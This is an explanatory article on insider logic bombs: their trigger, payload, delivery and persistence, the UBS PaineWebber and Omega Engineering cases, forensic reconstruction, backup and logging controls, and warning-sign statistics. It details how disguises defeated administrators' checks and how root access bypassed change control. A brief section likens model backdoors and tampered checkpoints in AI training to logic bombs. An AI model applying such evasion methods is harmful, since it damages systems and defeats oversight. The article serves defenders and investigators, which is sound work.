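# Logic bombs and time-delayed sabotage by technical insiders: how they escaped review and how to find them

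## What a logic bomb is and who plants one

A logic bomb is code hidden in a working system that does harm only when a set condition is met. The condition may be a date, in which case people also call the code a time bomb, or an event, such as the disabling of a particular user's account. Until then the system runs as usual. The *logic bomb* entry in the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary defines it as code that someone inserted on purpose, which rules out ordinary bugs that happen to surface on a certain day. The name comes from the idea that the code "explodes" when the event occurs, according to TechTarget's *logic bomb*.

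Most people who plant logic bombs are insiders, meaning current or former employees or contractors who have, or had, authorised access. *Chinese National Who Deployed "Kill Switch" Code on Employer's Network* (US Justice Department, 2025) describes the case of Davis Lu, a software developer at a company in Beachwood, Ohio, who lost some of his duties and system access in a 2018 reorganisation. In 2019 he put code on the company's network that would lock out every user if anyone disabled his account in Active Directory, the central register of who may log in. He named the code after the condition it checked, which was whether his account was still enabled. On 9 September the company placed him on leave and asked for his laptop, and the code ran, affecting thousands of users around the world. A court sentenced him to four years in prison.

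### Deletion, backdoor accounts and viruses

Lu also deleted colleagues' profile files and, on the day he had to hand in his laptop, encrypted data. Such deletions take effect while the culprit is at the keyboard, so an investigator can start by asking who was logged in at the time. A logic bomb can do its damage months after someone plants it.

A backdoor account is a login that an insider creates without permission in order to come back later. *Insider Threat Study* (Keeney, Cappelli and colleagues, 2005), a joint project of the US Secret Service and Carnegie Mellon University's CERT computer-security programme, examined 49 cases of insider sabotage between 1996 and 2002. In one case, an employee set up remote-access accounts for his supervisor, the chief financial officer and a vice president without telling them. After his dismissal, he logged in through these accounts unnoticed for two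 weeks before he attacked. The accounts did nothing by themselves, and closing them in time would have shut him out. Closing accounts does not disable a logic bomb already in place, and in Lu's case it set the code off.

A logic bomb need not copy itself between files or machines the way a virus does, although a virus can carry one, as the trade article *Logic bomb attacks* (2022) points out.

Extortion differs from all of these because an extortionist has to announce the attack to get paid, whereas someone who plants a logic bomb benefits for as long as nobody suspects anything. *Insider Cyber Extortion Plot Against Industrial Firm Lands Engineer in Prison* (Townsend, 2026) reports the sentencing of a former infrastructure engineer in New Jersey to 32 months in prison. The engineer deleted administrator accounts, reset hundreds of passwords and demanded 20 bitcoin to spare the company's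 servers.

### The four parts

The usual analysis divides a logic bomb into a trigger, a payload, a delivery mechanism and a persistence mechanism. It comes from the prosecution of Roger Duronio, whose code deleted files on more than a thousand computers at the brokerage UBS PaineWebber in 2002. Keith Jones, the prosecution's forensic expert, and Belani present this division in *Smoke 'em Out* (Belani and Jones, 2007), a set of conference slides about that case and others.

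Suppose a technician at a public library wants the forty reading-room computers to change their desktop background to a picture of a goose once the library cancels his staff card.

- The **trigger** is the condition that sets the code off, here the cancelled card. A small program checks for it once an hour.
- The **payload** is the part that does the harm, or in this case swaps the picture.
- The **delivery mechanism** gets the code onto the machines. The library already has a nightly job that sends the new opening hours to all forty computers, and the technician adds his files to it.
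- The **persistence mechanism** restarts the code after a reboot. The technician adds his program to the list of things each computer starts when someone switches it on; without that entry, the first power cut would end the prank.

A saboteur does not always have to build all four. *Spotlight On* (Cappelli, Caron and colleagues, 2008), a CERT paper on insiders who used programming in their attacks, describes a programmer who added two lines of code to his employer's main product, a communication interface between networks. Once triggered, the lines inserted the letter "i" at random into customers' transmissions. He did not need to build a delivery mechanism, because the company was already distributing the product, or a persistence mechanism, because his lines ran whenever the product did.

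A trigger with a payload isn't suspicious in itself either, because companies run plenty of legitimate programs that delete old files on a schedule. *Difuzer* (2021), which presents a tool for finding hidden, condition-dependent operations in Android apps, treats a logic bomb as one of these operations whose behaviour is malicious. It notes that no formal definition of "malicious" exists for a tool to apply. A clean-up job and a logic bomb may differ only in whether the system's owner wanted the files deleted, and a person has to judge that.

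### What the delay gains the saboteur, and what it costs

The most obvious advantage of a delay is that the saboteur can be gone when the code runs. The programmer with the stray letter had left the company, of his own accord, five months before his code went off. He had also checked the code in from his boss's computer under his boss's username, so an investigator would have found his boss's name first.

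Delay also defeats most testing. If the trigger condition is false when testers run the program, they see nothing wrong. *TriggerZoo* (2022), a collection of Android apps into which researchers inserted logic bombs, gives the example of code that runs only on a phone that uses a Russian mobile network and has two cameras. Analysts commonly test suspect apps on a simulated phone, which is unlikely to have that combination, so the harmful code doesn't run. An insider can evade testing more easily than an outsider who writes malware for strangers' phones, because he often knows when his colleagues test and on which machines.

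Delay can also make the culprit harder to identify. System logs, which record logins and changes, helped to identify the culprit in 70% of the cases for which Keeney and colleagues had the information, but organisations do not keep logs for ever. If a company erases them after ninety days and the code lies dormant for six months, the entry showing who installed it is gone by the time the code runs. Some saboteurs destroy the evidence themselves. A programmer who managed the network of a credit-service firm planted a time bomb that deleted or altered more than 50,000 debtor accounts at the end of a month, after the firm had dismissed him. He had written it to erase its own source code, and he had deleted the logs of his work on it.

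But the code also has to survive all that time in a system that other people maintain, and its author cannot easily find out whether it will work. Cappelli and colleagues describe a system administrator who feared layoffs and hid code in his organisation's server scripts. The code was set to wipe critical data from more than 70 servers on his next birthday, about six months away. He was not laid off, but he left the code in place. A programming error kept it from running on that birthday, and he allegedly fixed the error and set the code for the following one. A few months before that date, another administrator found the code by chance while investigating a system error and disabled it. By then it had been on the servers for at least a year.

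### Why administrators can get round the rules

The birthday case depended on root access, which comes with an administrator's job. Root access gives a person full rights over a computer that runs Unix, a family of operating systems common on company servers. That person can read, change or delete any file, including the logs. At least one person needs this access to repair the machine.

Companies try to limit the danger by separating development systems from production systems. Programmers write and test code on a development system, where a mistake harms no customer, while the production system is the one in live use. Change control is the set of rules and tools used to record, approve and release changes to production. Its strictest form includes two-person approval, a technical rule that blocks any change until someone other than its author has approved it. For two-person control in general,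 the glossary in Keeney and colleagues also requires each person to be capable of recognising an incorrect or unauthorised step, so a colleague who approves code he cannot follow does not meet the requirement.

These controls apply to the official route from development to production. An administrator with root access to a production machine can bypass them by editing a file directly on that machine. Server maintenance scripts are a convenient place for a logic bomb. One contractor CERT studied put his in the script that rotates log files, and a second copy in the script that ran when his supervisor logged in. Someone with root access to the computer that runs the change-tracking tool may also be able to alter its records. Two-person approval helps only if no single administrator can disable it, and CERT found such checks missing or unmonitored in the cases it studied.

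Employers had given 57% of the saboteurs in the 2005 study administrator rights on hiring, and another 33% some other form of privileged access.

### How often it happens

Documented logic bombs are rare. By December 2008, CERT had catalogued more than 200 insider cases. Cappelli and colleagues found programming techniques in 15 of them and logic bombs in six, or at most 3% of the catalogue. The count of six is approximate, because their case summaries describe seven schemes that fit the definition.

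In those summaries, system administrators planted five of the seven bombs, two of them as contractors, and programmers planted the other two. The fifteen also included technical managers, consultants, students, a salesman and a computer technician, none of whom used a logic bomb. Ten of the fifteen wanted revenge on their employer and four wanted money. Ten were still employees when they committed the act, while in the 2005 study, which covered sabotage by any method, 59% had already left. The sample is too small to support a firm conclusion, but the difference is what one would expect. A former employee who still knows a password can delete files, but a bomb usually has to be planted while its author has broad access to the system.

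Later figures show the same pattern. The seventh edition of CERT's *Common Sense Guide to Managing Insider Risk* (Gardner, Horneman and colleagues, 2021) draws on a collection that had grown to more than 3,000 incidents. It lists the insertion of malicious code in 42 incidents, the modification of critical data in 135 and its deletion in 91. Malicious code is a wider class than logic bombs, so the number of bombs is presumably lower. The 42 should not be converted into a percentage of 3,000, because the guide's charts do not cover the whole collection. The chart of incidents by type, for example, counts 1,314.

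Nobody knows the true number. Victims often keep quiet, which Keeney and colleagues attribute to damage too small to prosecute, too little evidence, or fear of publicity. The CERT collection is narrower still, because it includes only incidents in which a court convicted the insider or found him liable. Gardner and colleagues cite a survey by the Ponemon Institute, a research firm, in which 60% of organisations had at least twenty insider incidents a year. That implies far more incidents than the collection's 3,000 cases in two decades, though few of them may have been sabotage, since the guide's definition of an insider threat includes careless acts as well as malicious ones.

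Other bombs are never discovered. The trigger may never occur, a programming error may permanently disable the code, or the company may scrap the server with the code still on it. According to *Difuzer*, a malware writer can, with little effort, produce triggered code that most tests of a running program will miss. The catalogues therefore over-represent bombs that went off or that a colleague found by chance, and culprits who left enough evidence for a court. This makes them a poor guide to how many attacks succeed, although they are a sound guide to how such attacks work.

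### The same danger in AI training

Companies that train AI models depend on engineers and administrators with the same powers, and there are specialized terms for the things these people could tamper with.

Training code is the programs and settings that turn data into a trained AI model. It is ordinary software, so an insider can hide something in it much as they could in any other program.

Model weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that are set during training and determine what a model does. A reviewer cannot read them line by line, like a program's code, to see what the model will do.

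A checkpoint is a copy of a model's weights saved at one point during training. Long training runs produce many of them, and each is a file that someone with access could alter or replace.

A model backdoor is planted behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a trigger, such as a certain phrase. Despite its name, it resembles a logic bomb more than a backdoor account, because it lies dormant until the trigger appears and gives nobody access.

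The best starting point for anyone protecting a system or investigating an attack on one is how a logic bomb is built, and the surest way to learn that is from one that investigators have taken apart. The next topics are the warning signs that a colleague may be planning an attack, control over what goes into production, and the handling of departures, when many of these attacks go off. The search for code that got past all these measures follows. AI training comes last because each of these methods needs to be tested again there.

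## Investigating a logic bomb after it fires: UBS PaineWebber, 2002

Roger Duronio was a Unix systems administrator at the brokerage UBS PaineWebber in Weehawken, New Jersey. He earned $125,000 a year and expected a $50,000 bonus. On 22 February 2002, after a poor year for the markets, the company paid him a bonus of $32,500. *Ex-Boss Describes Sys Admin's Anger During PaineWebber Sabotage Trial* (Gaudin, 2006) reports his manager Rajeev Khanna's testimony that Duronio asked that day for a written contract covering his pay and said he would start packing if he didn't have one by the end of the day. Khanna took the request to his own supervisor and to the personnel department, but no contract came. When Khanna walked Duronio back to his desk to collect his things, they were already in a box.

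Duronio went straight from the office to his broker to buy put options on UBS shares. A put option gives its holder the right to sell 100 shares at a fixed price up to a set date, so it gains value if the share price falls. He had never bought one before that month. Between 5 February and 1 March he spent $23,025 on 330 put options, 96% of them on UBS shares, according to a Secret Service agent's testimony reported in *UBS Trial: Defense Attacks 'Sloppy' Investigation* (Gaudin, 2006). The UBS options expired on 15 March.

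At 9:30 on Monday 4 March, as the stock market opened, UBS servers across the country began deleting their files. The share price held steady, and Duronio lost his entire investment. In July 2006 a jury convicted him of securities fraud and computer fraud but acquitted him on two counts of mail fraud. The judge sentenced him to 97 months in prison, the top of the advisory range, and ordered him to pay $3.1 million in restitution, according to *Former UBS Computer Systems Manager Gets 97 Months* (US Justice Department, 2006).

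The bonus cannot be the whole explanation. According to the indictment, as summarised in *Disgruntled UBS PaineWebber Employee Charged* (US Justice Department, 2002), Duronio began working on the code in about November 2001, three months before the company paid him. He may have expected a smaller bonus, since he managed a few people and had taken part in talks that autumn about reducing bonuses. Either way, an investigator who examined only the days around his resignation would have missed most of the evidence.

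### How the code worked

The whole program ran to between 50 and 70 lines, and the slides by Belani and Jones go through it part by part.

The trigger was a timer with four nested checks. It first checked whether the month was March, April or May, and if not, slept for ten days before checking again. If the month matched, it checked whether the day was Monday, and if not, slept for a day. On a Monday, it checked whether the hour was nine or later, and if not, slept for an hour. It then checked whether it was half past the hour, sleeping for a minute at a time until it was. The deletion began once all four checks succeeded.

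Such long sleeps make a timer imprecise. A copy that checked the month on 25 February would have slept until 7 March and missed the trigger date, Monday 4 March. But the installation script also set a second copy to start at 9:30 on Friday 1 March. That copy slept a day at a time, so it would have woken at 9:30 each morning until Monday, when every condition was true. This probably explains why so many machines deleted their files at the same minute.

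The payload was the ordinary Unix delete command, which every server already had. An installation script delivered the logic bomb to a list of machines. On each one, it installed the timer twice under two different names, copied the delete command under the name "mrm" and started the timer. To make the bomb persist, the script also added a few lines to the existing startup script that turns on network file sharing.

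Duronio's lawyer, Chris Adams, called the code "unsophisticated and sophomoric". It was simple, but each disguise would have defeated a check that a busy administrator might make.

| Disguise | Check it would have defeated | Check that would still have worked |
|---|---|---|
| The timer slept for up to ten days at a time | Looking for programs that keep the processor busy | Listing every running program, including idle ones, and finding out who installed it |
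| The conditions stayed false until March | Running the program to see what it does | Running it on an isolated copy of the server with the date moved forward |
| The delete command had a new name | Searching files and command records for the usual name | Comparing file contents, since a renamed copy is identical to the original |
| The timer's names resembled those of system files | Skimming a directory or a list of running programs | Comparing the files present with those the system's maker supplied |
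| The startup lines sat inside an existing script | Looking for new startup files, or rebooting to clear out stray programs | Comparing the script with a saved copy |
| An administrator's script distributed everything from a central server | Watching for break-ins from outside | Matching each file sent to the branches with an approved change |

Sources disagree about the number of machines. The Justice Department counted some 1,000 of about 1,500 networked computers in branch offices, and Belani and Jones say over 1,000. InformationWeek's *UBS Trial Puts Insider Security Threats At Center Stage* reports that the code took down about 2,000 servers. Mike Worman, an analyst who reviewed the evidence, wrote on the website of SANS, a security-training organisation, that Duronio had hidden "several thousand copies". The sources may partly differ because they counted different things. With two copies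 on each machine, 1,000 machines would hold 2,000 copies, and some servers may have stopped working because they depended on others that had lost their files. The safest figure to use is "over 1,000", which appears in the prosecution expert's formal conclusions.

### From the logs to a bedroom dresser

Keith Jones, the prosecution's expert, joined the case a little more than a year after the attack. He had no intact server to examine, so he worked from twenty backup tapes of the most relevant servers, sixteen of the more than seventy tapes from the branches, and several sets of logs. His task was to connect the code's installation to a person, which he did in four steps.

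1. Records from Verizon, Duronio's internet provider, showed which internet address his home connection had and when he was online.
2. The logs of UBS's virtual private network (VPN), the encrypted connection through which staff worked from home, showed his username connecting from that address.
3. The login records on the central server showed the same username opening a session from the VPN. In the example on the slides, the session ran from 3:08 to 3:47 in the afternoon.
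4. The switch-user log, which records each change from one account to another, showed a change at 3:09. Only someone with root access could have installed the code, so this step was essential.

Jones then compared these times with the backup tapes, which showed when someone had created or changed the pieces of the bomb. He testified that the sessions from Duronio's home coincided with that work.

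All this pointed to Duronio's account and his home connection, but someone else might have used them. The search of his house linked the code to him more closely. Gaudin (2006), in *UBS Trial: Parts of Attack Code Found At Defendant's Home*, reports that fourteen Secret Service agents spent four hours there on 21 March, seventeen days after the attack. They found a folded sheet of program code on the dresser in the main bedroom. Gregory O'Neil, the lead agent, recognised tests for Monday and for half past nine, and the letters "mrm". The top line was a file name, and the Secret Service later found a file with that name and the same contents on two of the hard drives from the house. Belani and Jones show that the timer on UBS's central server had been built from a source file with nearly the same name.

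Some of the logs were easier to forge than others. Anyone with root access on the central server could have altered its login and switch-user records, and a UBS vice president agreed in court that a root user with specialised tools could also have edited the VPN log. Nobody at UBS could alter Verizon's records, but Verizon had none for several of the dates on which someone planted or changed the code, so its records confirmed only some of the sessions.

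### The case for the defence

Adams argued that someone else had used Duronio's account, and UBS's security practices made that easy to believe. Forty administrators shared one root password. Network Computing's *Verdict's In* (2006) recounts that more than one person could log in with the same username at the same time, and that the company's logs could not show which root user had given a command. Someone had also found a back door on a server in the main data centre the year before. Elvira Maria Rodriguez, an IT manager, testified that on the morning of the attack she had monitored the network from a colleague's computer, where he had left a root session open.

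Network Computing quotes Jones as saying that UBS's security was strong and that the company knew its weaknesses. Even if that is true, a shared password still leaves forty suspects. The connection from Duronio's home answers this objection better, because a colleague who borrowed his username would normally have appeared in the VPN log under the colleague's own internet address. Adams therefore had to explain why the log showed Duronio's home internet address, and he suggested that an attacker had faked it.

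Security specialists consulted for *Spoofing Defense Dissed By Security Experts* (Gaudin, 2006) rejected this theory. Sending a message with a false return address is easy, but installing code takes hundreds or thousands of messages in both directions, and the sender has to quote back a number from the server's replies. Those replies go to the real owner of the address, so the forger would have to guess the number from about four billion possibilities. The VPN's encryption was a further obstacle.

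Kevin Faulkner, the defence's forensic expert, told the jury that root users can edit too many of the logs for any to count as good evidence, according to Bank Systems & Technology's *Defense Witness In UBS Trial Says Not Enough Evidence To Make Case*. He was right about the logs on UBS's own machines, which a colleague could have forged afterwards. But the forger would have had to make his entries agree with Verizon's records, which he could not see, and get the timer's source code onto two drives in Duronio's house.

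Faulkner also objected that the tapes were incomplete. He had 6.5 gigabytes of data from a central server that could hold up to 30, and one tape was missing. Nobody knew how full the server had been, so the missing share is uncertain, but Adams suggested to Jones that he lacked three-quarters of the puzzle. Jones replied that he had enough pieces to see a boat, and that more pieces might show a second boat but could not remove the first. TaoSecurity's *Signs of Desperation from Duronio Defense Team* (2006) quotes the exchange and treats it as a win for Jones. It was only a partial win, because although more data could not have erased the traces of Duronio's account, it might have shown somebody else working on the same files, as Adams was suggesting.

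No one had a forensic image of the central server either, an exact copy of the whole disk that includes whatever remains of deleted files. Jones answered that images would have been little use once the code had deleted everything. The Omega case, described below, suggests otherwise, since the expert there found the bomb in an image of the damaged server.

The rest of the defence concerned the investigators. UBS had first called in @Stake, a security company that employed former hackers, and one of them, Karl Kasper, had signed evidence forms with his professional pseudonym, John Tan. Adams argued that nobody could trust anything Kasper had touched. In InformationWeek's *Can You Ever Trust A Hacker?* (2006), Kasper answered that he had told the Secret Service about the pseudonym at their first meeting and that @Stake had kept the evidence in locked containers, recorded every transfer and filmed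 the entrance. Those precautions matter more than his past as a hacker. Signing with a pseudonym was still an avoidable mistake, because it gave the defence a reason to attack the documents meant to show that the evidence was sound.

@Stake also found two short strings related to the malicious code on the computer of another administrator, a friend of Duronio's. The strings were in swap space, the part of a disk that holds data for running programs. @Stake thought it unlikely that the friend had taken part. He had helped restore the network after the attack, which could explain the strings. Gaudin (2006) reports that investigators considered him only a witness and did not seize his computer. UBS had disposed of it by the time of the trial. Imaging the disk early would have taken little effort and would have let both sides test the explanation.

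In his closing speech Adams went further and said that investigators had planted the evidence in the house. The printout carried an unidentified fingerprint that was not Duronio's, and the Secret Service had copied the hard drives at its own office and found the code only afterwards. According to Network Computing's *Defense: Government Was Out To Get UBS Sys Admin* (2006), the prosecutor replied that this would have taken a conspiracy among UBS, Jones, the Secret Service and the prosecutors, and that the defence had not mentioned planted evidence until the last day. Adams had little choice by then, because weak security at UBS might explain the logs but could not explain a file on Duronio's own drives.

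### Getting the servers back

At 9:30 on the morning of the attack, Rodriguez heard her computer beep and found the screen frozen, then saw that sixty calls had come in at once. About 8,000 brokers could not trade, and another 9,000 staff could not use their computers.

At first, restored systems went down again within minutes, according to the trial report *Nightmare On Wall Street*. The timer's design is a likely reason. It checked whether the hour was nine or later and the minute was thirty or later, so on that Monday the conditions were true again in the second half of every hour. A tape made after Duronio installed the bomb would also have contained it, and restoring from that tape would have put the timer and its startup lines back.

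While restoring a main server, Rodriguez noticed that the system hung whenever it ran the unfamiliar command "mrm". She renamed the command so that the timer could not find it, restarted the server and saw that it no longer deleted anything. Her team then sent the fix to all the branches. Duronio had made this easier by disguising the delete command as "mrm". If the timer had used the command's normal name, renaming it would have broken legitimate programs.

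Restoring one type of server took 30 to 60 minutes. The other type, which made up two-thirds of the total, took about two hours, or four to six if there were problems. For 2,000 servers, that comes to at least 3,000 hours of work. UBS took 400 to 500 of its own people off their normal jobs and sent 200 IBM technicians to the branches. Most of the bill was for outside help. *Forensics Expert Attempts To Link UBS Attack And Defendant* (Gaudin, 2006) lists $1,987,036 for technical consultants, $898,780 for hardware and $260,473 for the investigation. The company never published a figure for lost business.

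About 20% of the servers had no backup tapes, which was the main reason some servers never fully recovered. "We just had to learn to live with it," Rodriguez testified. She estimated that fixing everything would have taken her a year of doing nothing else.

For the next two or three years she took critical servers offline before each 4 March, in case a copy of the code had survived. That may have been the wrong date. The timer, as Belani and Jones draw it, checked for a Monday in spring, not a particular day of the month, and in 2003 the first Monday in March was the 3rd. Anyone planning such a precaution should work out the date from the code rather than use the anniversary.

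### Omega Engineering, 1996: the backups had gone too

A time bomb at Omega Engineering, a maker of measuring instruments, hit a single server but did more lasting harm. Timothy Lloyd was the only systems administrator at its plant in Bridgeport, New Jersey. The appeal-court opinion *United States of America v. Timothy Lloyd* (Sloviter, 2001) sets out the evidence from his trial. Prosecution witnesses said that in late June 1996 he told manufacturing staff to save their files on the central server and stop making their own backups. On 1 July he took out the server's backup tape. Omega fired him on 10 July after repeated complaints that he had intimidated colleagues.

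When the first worker logged in on 31 July, the server began deleting about 1,200 programs that ran the plant's machines, while displaying a message that it was "fixing" a section of itself. *Case Study of Insider Sabotage* (Gaudin, 2000) describes the six lines responsible. The first login after 30 July, by any user, triggered them. They opened an account with full rights and no password, ran a standard delete program altered to display "fixing" instead of "deleting", and purged the deleted files so that nobody could recover them.

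The plant manager searched for the backup tape and telephoned Lloyd repeatedly, but Lloyd said he did not have it. In August the Secret Service found two tapes at his house, one with his name and the date 1 July on it. Someone had erased both by reformatting them after the crash. Lloyd said they were backups of his home computer, according to Computerworld's *Jury Convicts Net Manager in Landmark Case* (2000).

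Omega's investigators had an exact copy of the damaged server's disk, which UBS's investigators lacked. Greg Olson, an expert at the data-recovery company Ontrack, searched it for commands commonly used in mass deletion and pieced the six lines together from what remained. He then attached a workstation to a copy of the server and logged in with the date set to 1 January, 30 April, 29 July and 30 July. Nothing happened. When he set the date to 31 July, the server deleted everything. This test is stronger evidence than an expert's reading of the code, because anyone with the same copy can repeat it.

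Olson found the same six lines on a hard drive from Lloyd's house. He also found three earlier versions on the server, dated 21 February, 21 April and 30 May 1996. Two of them targeted a nearly empty test folder. Lloyd's time cards showed that he worked late on those dates or a few days before. A saboteur has to test a logic bomb to know whether it will work, and the tests at Omega left dated files.

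Lloyd's lawyers, like Duronio's, pointed to loose controls on network access. One government witness conceded that at least seven employees had full rights to the network, and a man who had helped to install it said that everyone who logged on had them. In both cases, the defence had much more difficulty explaining the copy of the code at the defendant's home. The jury convicted Lloyd of computer sabotage in May 2000. The trial judge set the verdict aside because a juror had heard a news report about a computer virus during the deliberations, but the appeal court reinstated it in 2001. Computerworld's *Computer saboteur sentenced to federal prison* reports that Lloyd was sentenced to 41 months in prison and ordered to pay more than $2 million.

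The recovery costs show how much the backups were worth. Omega spent $2 million reprogramming its machines after losing one server, while UBS spent $3.1 million restoring between 1,000 and 2,000 servers, or roughly $1,600 to $3,100 each. Omega also attributed about $10 million in lost sales and other costs to the attack and eventually laid off 80 people. Two former employees testified for the defence that they had ignored or never heard of the rule against private backups, and that their computers had kept working from their own floppy disks.

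### What has to exist before the attack

A log kept only on a machine where an administrator has root access is weak evidence for or against him. The system has to copy each entry, as it is written, to a computer on which he has no rights. Belani and Jones concluded from the Duronio case and two others that logs outside the insider's control were the key to solving them. They recommend recording administrators' actions in a central, read-only store and, as far as possible, having people who do not administer the systems review the logs. At UBS, only the telephone company's log clearly met this standard, and it did so by luck.

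The log entries also have to identify a person. If forty people log in directly as root, even a perfect log shows only that one of the forty did it. Each administrator therefore needs a personal account and password, and should be able to get root access only through that account. The systems' clocks have to agree, because Jones's reconstruction depended on a login at 3:08 and a switch of user at 3:09. The company also has to keep the logs long enough to cover the saboteur's preparations, which in Duronio's case began about four months before the code ran.

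For backups, the two cases suggest four requirements:

- They must cover every server that the business cannot do without. UBS had none for about a fifth of its servers.
- The administrator must not be able to reach all the copies. Gaudin's checklist after the Omega trial includes a sign-out record for tapes and an up-to-date copy at another site. A sign-out record alone would have shown that Lloyd had the tape, but only the second copy would have saved the programs.
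- Some must be older than the bomb. A company that reuses its tapes every month will have a copy of the bomb on all of them by the time it goes off, and will then have to find and remove the code before it can safely restore anything.
- Someone other than the administrator must regularly restore a server from them. Otherwise the company has only his word that the tapes work.

Recovery can also destroy evidence, because restoring a server overwrites whatever the attack left on its disk. Jones remarked that companies in this position mostly want to get things "back up and running", which is understandable with thousands of brokers idle. A company can recover quickly and still preserve evidence if it decides in advance to set aside a few damaged disks, including the central server's, and restore onto replacement hardware, which UBS was buying anyway.

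The log store and the tape store have administrators too, so the organization still has to trust someone. But if those administrators don't also run the servers, one person acting alone can no longer destroy a system along with its backups and the record of who did it.

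## Noticing warning signs before the act

Good logs and backups limit the damage after a logic bomb goes off, but employers would rather stop the saboteur earlier. In most known cases, somebody at work had noticed that something was wrong before the attack. However, many people who arrive late, quarrel with colleagues or resent their boss never sabotage anything.

### Forty-nine cases, traced backwards

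The main evidence is still the 2005 study by Keeney and colleagues. The researchers searched news and court databases and Secret Service case files. They kept incidents from 1996 to 2002 in critical US sectors, such as banking, telecommunications or public health, where the insider mainly wanted to damage the organisation or hurt a particular person. For each incident, they worked backwards from the harm to when the insider first had the idea.

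The researchers used investigators' reports, court records, news articles and interviews with 25 companies and 39 police or prosecuting agencies, but they interviewed only one of the 49 insiders. Most of what the study reports about motive therefore comes from victims and investigators.

| What the researchers looked for | Share of cases | Details |
|---|---|---|
| A specific event or series of events that set the insider off | 92% | Most often loss of the job, a dispute with an employer, or a demotion or transfer |
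| A grievance | 85% | Nearly always about work |
| A wish for revenge | 84% | Often alongside other motives |
| Earlier behaviour that worried someone | 80% | Lateness, absence, arguments, poor work |
| A reputation for being disgruntled | 57% | |
| Other people who knew something of the plan or activity | 31% | Mostly colleagues |
| Technical preparations | 27% | Building and testing a logic bomb, sabotaging backups, installing backdoors |

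Each percentage excludes cases where the researchers lacked the information. The difference between the second and fifth rows suggests that at least a quarter of the saboteurs had a grievance but did not seem disgruntled to anyone. Colleagues knew something of the plan in about one case in five. A fifth of the insiders made direct threats, but only one threatened his target in person. The others told third parties, so a manager would have heard of the threat only if somebody passed it on.

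In one case, warning signs appeared for weeks. A support technician wrote to his employer that if he had to fix modems he would do it "with very little effort and no attention to detail", and told a colleague that he might end up pummelling the owner. He then resigned, and the owner let him keep his email account as a paying customer. Several weeks later, he used bogus accounts he had created to change the administrative passwords and delete the billing system and two databases. Before the attack, he had told a relative and a former colleague by email that he meant to harm the company.

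Other cases left almost no time to notice warning signs. A graphic artist who had built his company's website learned that the president planned to suspend him for absenteeism and vandalised the site later that day.

### CERT's model of escalation

In *The “Big Picture” of Insider IT Sabotage Across U.S. Critical Infrastructures*, Moore, Cappelli and Trzeciak (2008) looked for a common course of events in the 30 cases with the fullest files. They illustrated the result with Ian, a fictional system administrator they had invented for training courses.

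1. **Expectation.** For four years Ian is the only administrator at a growing company and runs its systems as he likes. The more freedom he gets, the more he expects.
2. **Disappointment.** The company chooses someone else as lead administrator. In the real cases the disappointment might be a small bonus, or a new supervisor who starts to enforce rules that everyone had ignored.
3. **Disgruntlement.** Ian's resentment begins to show in his behaviour, and he disrupts work.
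4. **Sanction.** Managers punish the behaviour. A reprimand settles some people down, but it gives others a second grievance, which leads to worse behaviour and further punishment.
5. **Preparation.** The insider collects ways into the system that his employer doesn't know about, and these make his next steps easier to hide. Ian has a colleague's password, which the two of them shared months earlier. On the day the company dismisses him, he uses it to plant a logic bomb that goes off a week later.

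Managers may miss these warning signs because of the "trust trap". They trust an employee, so they let monitoring lapse. They then find fewer warning signs, which seems to justify their trust. An employer can break this cycle only by continuing to monitor even the employees it trusts.

Gardner and colleagues describe a real case that took a similar course. A network administrator for a government body had built its network and was the only person with the passwords. After his employer reprimanded him for poor performance, he threatened a colleague. His managers moved him to another project, but he refused to hand over the passwords. They dismissed him and had him arrested, and then could not get into their main network for nearly two weeks. His colleagues discovered that he had set the system to fail if anyone reset it without the right passwords, which is close to a logic bomb triggered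 by a reset.

The model's figures are higher than those of the original study. All 30 insiders had unmet expectations, 97% had worried a supervisor or colleague beforehand, and 87% had made technical preparations that their employers failed to detect. The last figure exceeds the 27% in the table because Moore and colleagues used a much broader definition, which includes failing to make backups, failing to document software and using the internet inappropriately at work. Many administrators have done at least one of these without planning an attack.

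They also found that all 30 insiders had a "personal predisposition" to such acts. The examples range from arrests and bullying to panic attacks, seizure disorders and poor personal hygiene. Anyone who already knows that a man sabotaged his employer and searches his history for any item on so long a list will nearly always find one. Choosing the cases with the fullest files raises the figures further, because those files record more possible signs. The model is a plausible account of how these attacks developed, but its creators say that nobody can confidently generalise from these cases to others.

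### How many innocent people show the same signs?

Duronio's small bonus was an unmet expectation, but after a poor year for the markets, other UBS employees presumably had the same disappointment. Neither CERT study examined employees who had such disappointments and did not commit sabotage. The studies therefore show how common the signs are among saboteurs, but not how many people with the signs become saboteurs, which is what an employer needs to know.

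An invented example shows how far apart these two figures can be. Suppose an organisation has 10,000 staff with privileged access, and one of them commits sabotage each year. A warning sign picks out 80% of saboteurs and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. In an average year it flags 0.8 saboteurs and 5% of the other 9,999 people, which is about 500. The share of flagged people who are saboteurs is then:

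0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 500) ≈ 0.0016, or 0.16%

Over ten years the organisation would flag eight saboteurs, miss two and raise about 5,000 false alarms. A flagged person would be 16 times as likely to be a saboteur as the average member of staff, but the risk would still be small because the average is so low.

| Warning sign | Saboteurs flagged per year | Others flagged per year | Saboteurs as a share of those flagged |
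|---|---|---|---|
| Picks out 80% of saboteurs and 5% of others | 0.8 | 500 | 0.16% |
| Picks out 80% of saboteurs and 20% of others | 0.8 | 2,000 | 0.04% |
| The first sign together with a second, which picks out 50% of saboteurs and 1% of others | 0.4 | 5 | About 7% |

The second row is probably more realistic if the sign is "behaviour that worried someone", because lateness, arguments and poor work are common. One saboteur a year among 10,000 people is probably also too high an estimate, even if most cases never became public, because the 49 cases amount to seven a year across all the critical sectors of the United States.

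Requiring two signs greatly reduces false alarms but misses more saboteurs. The calculation in the third row works only if the signs are independent, meaning that innocent people who show the first are no more likely than other innocent people to show the second. Two signs that reflect a person's mood are not independent, because someone going through a divorce may be both late and short-tempered. A grievance and an unexplained change to a server script are less likely to occur together by chance.

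To replace the invented 5% with a measured figure, researchers would have to look for the same signs in people who never attacked. The research organisation MITRE came closest in a 2021 experiment, described in its *Cyber Indicators of Malicious Insider Threat* (2024). MITRE asked 150 employees to find sensitive information on a live company network, collect it and send it out without getting caught. In one group's scenario, this was ordinary work for a government customer. A second group was told to send the information to a competitor. A third had the same instructions as the second but also had deep expertise in computer attack and defence. Sensors recorded everyone's activity from a week before the task until a week after it.

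Some combinations of signs did usefully distinguish the groups. But anomaly detection, the common technique of flagging departures from normal activity, did not help detect insider risk. MITRE's later summary of its experiments (2024) added that many events that seem important have no real diagnostic value.

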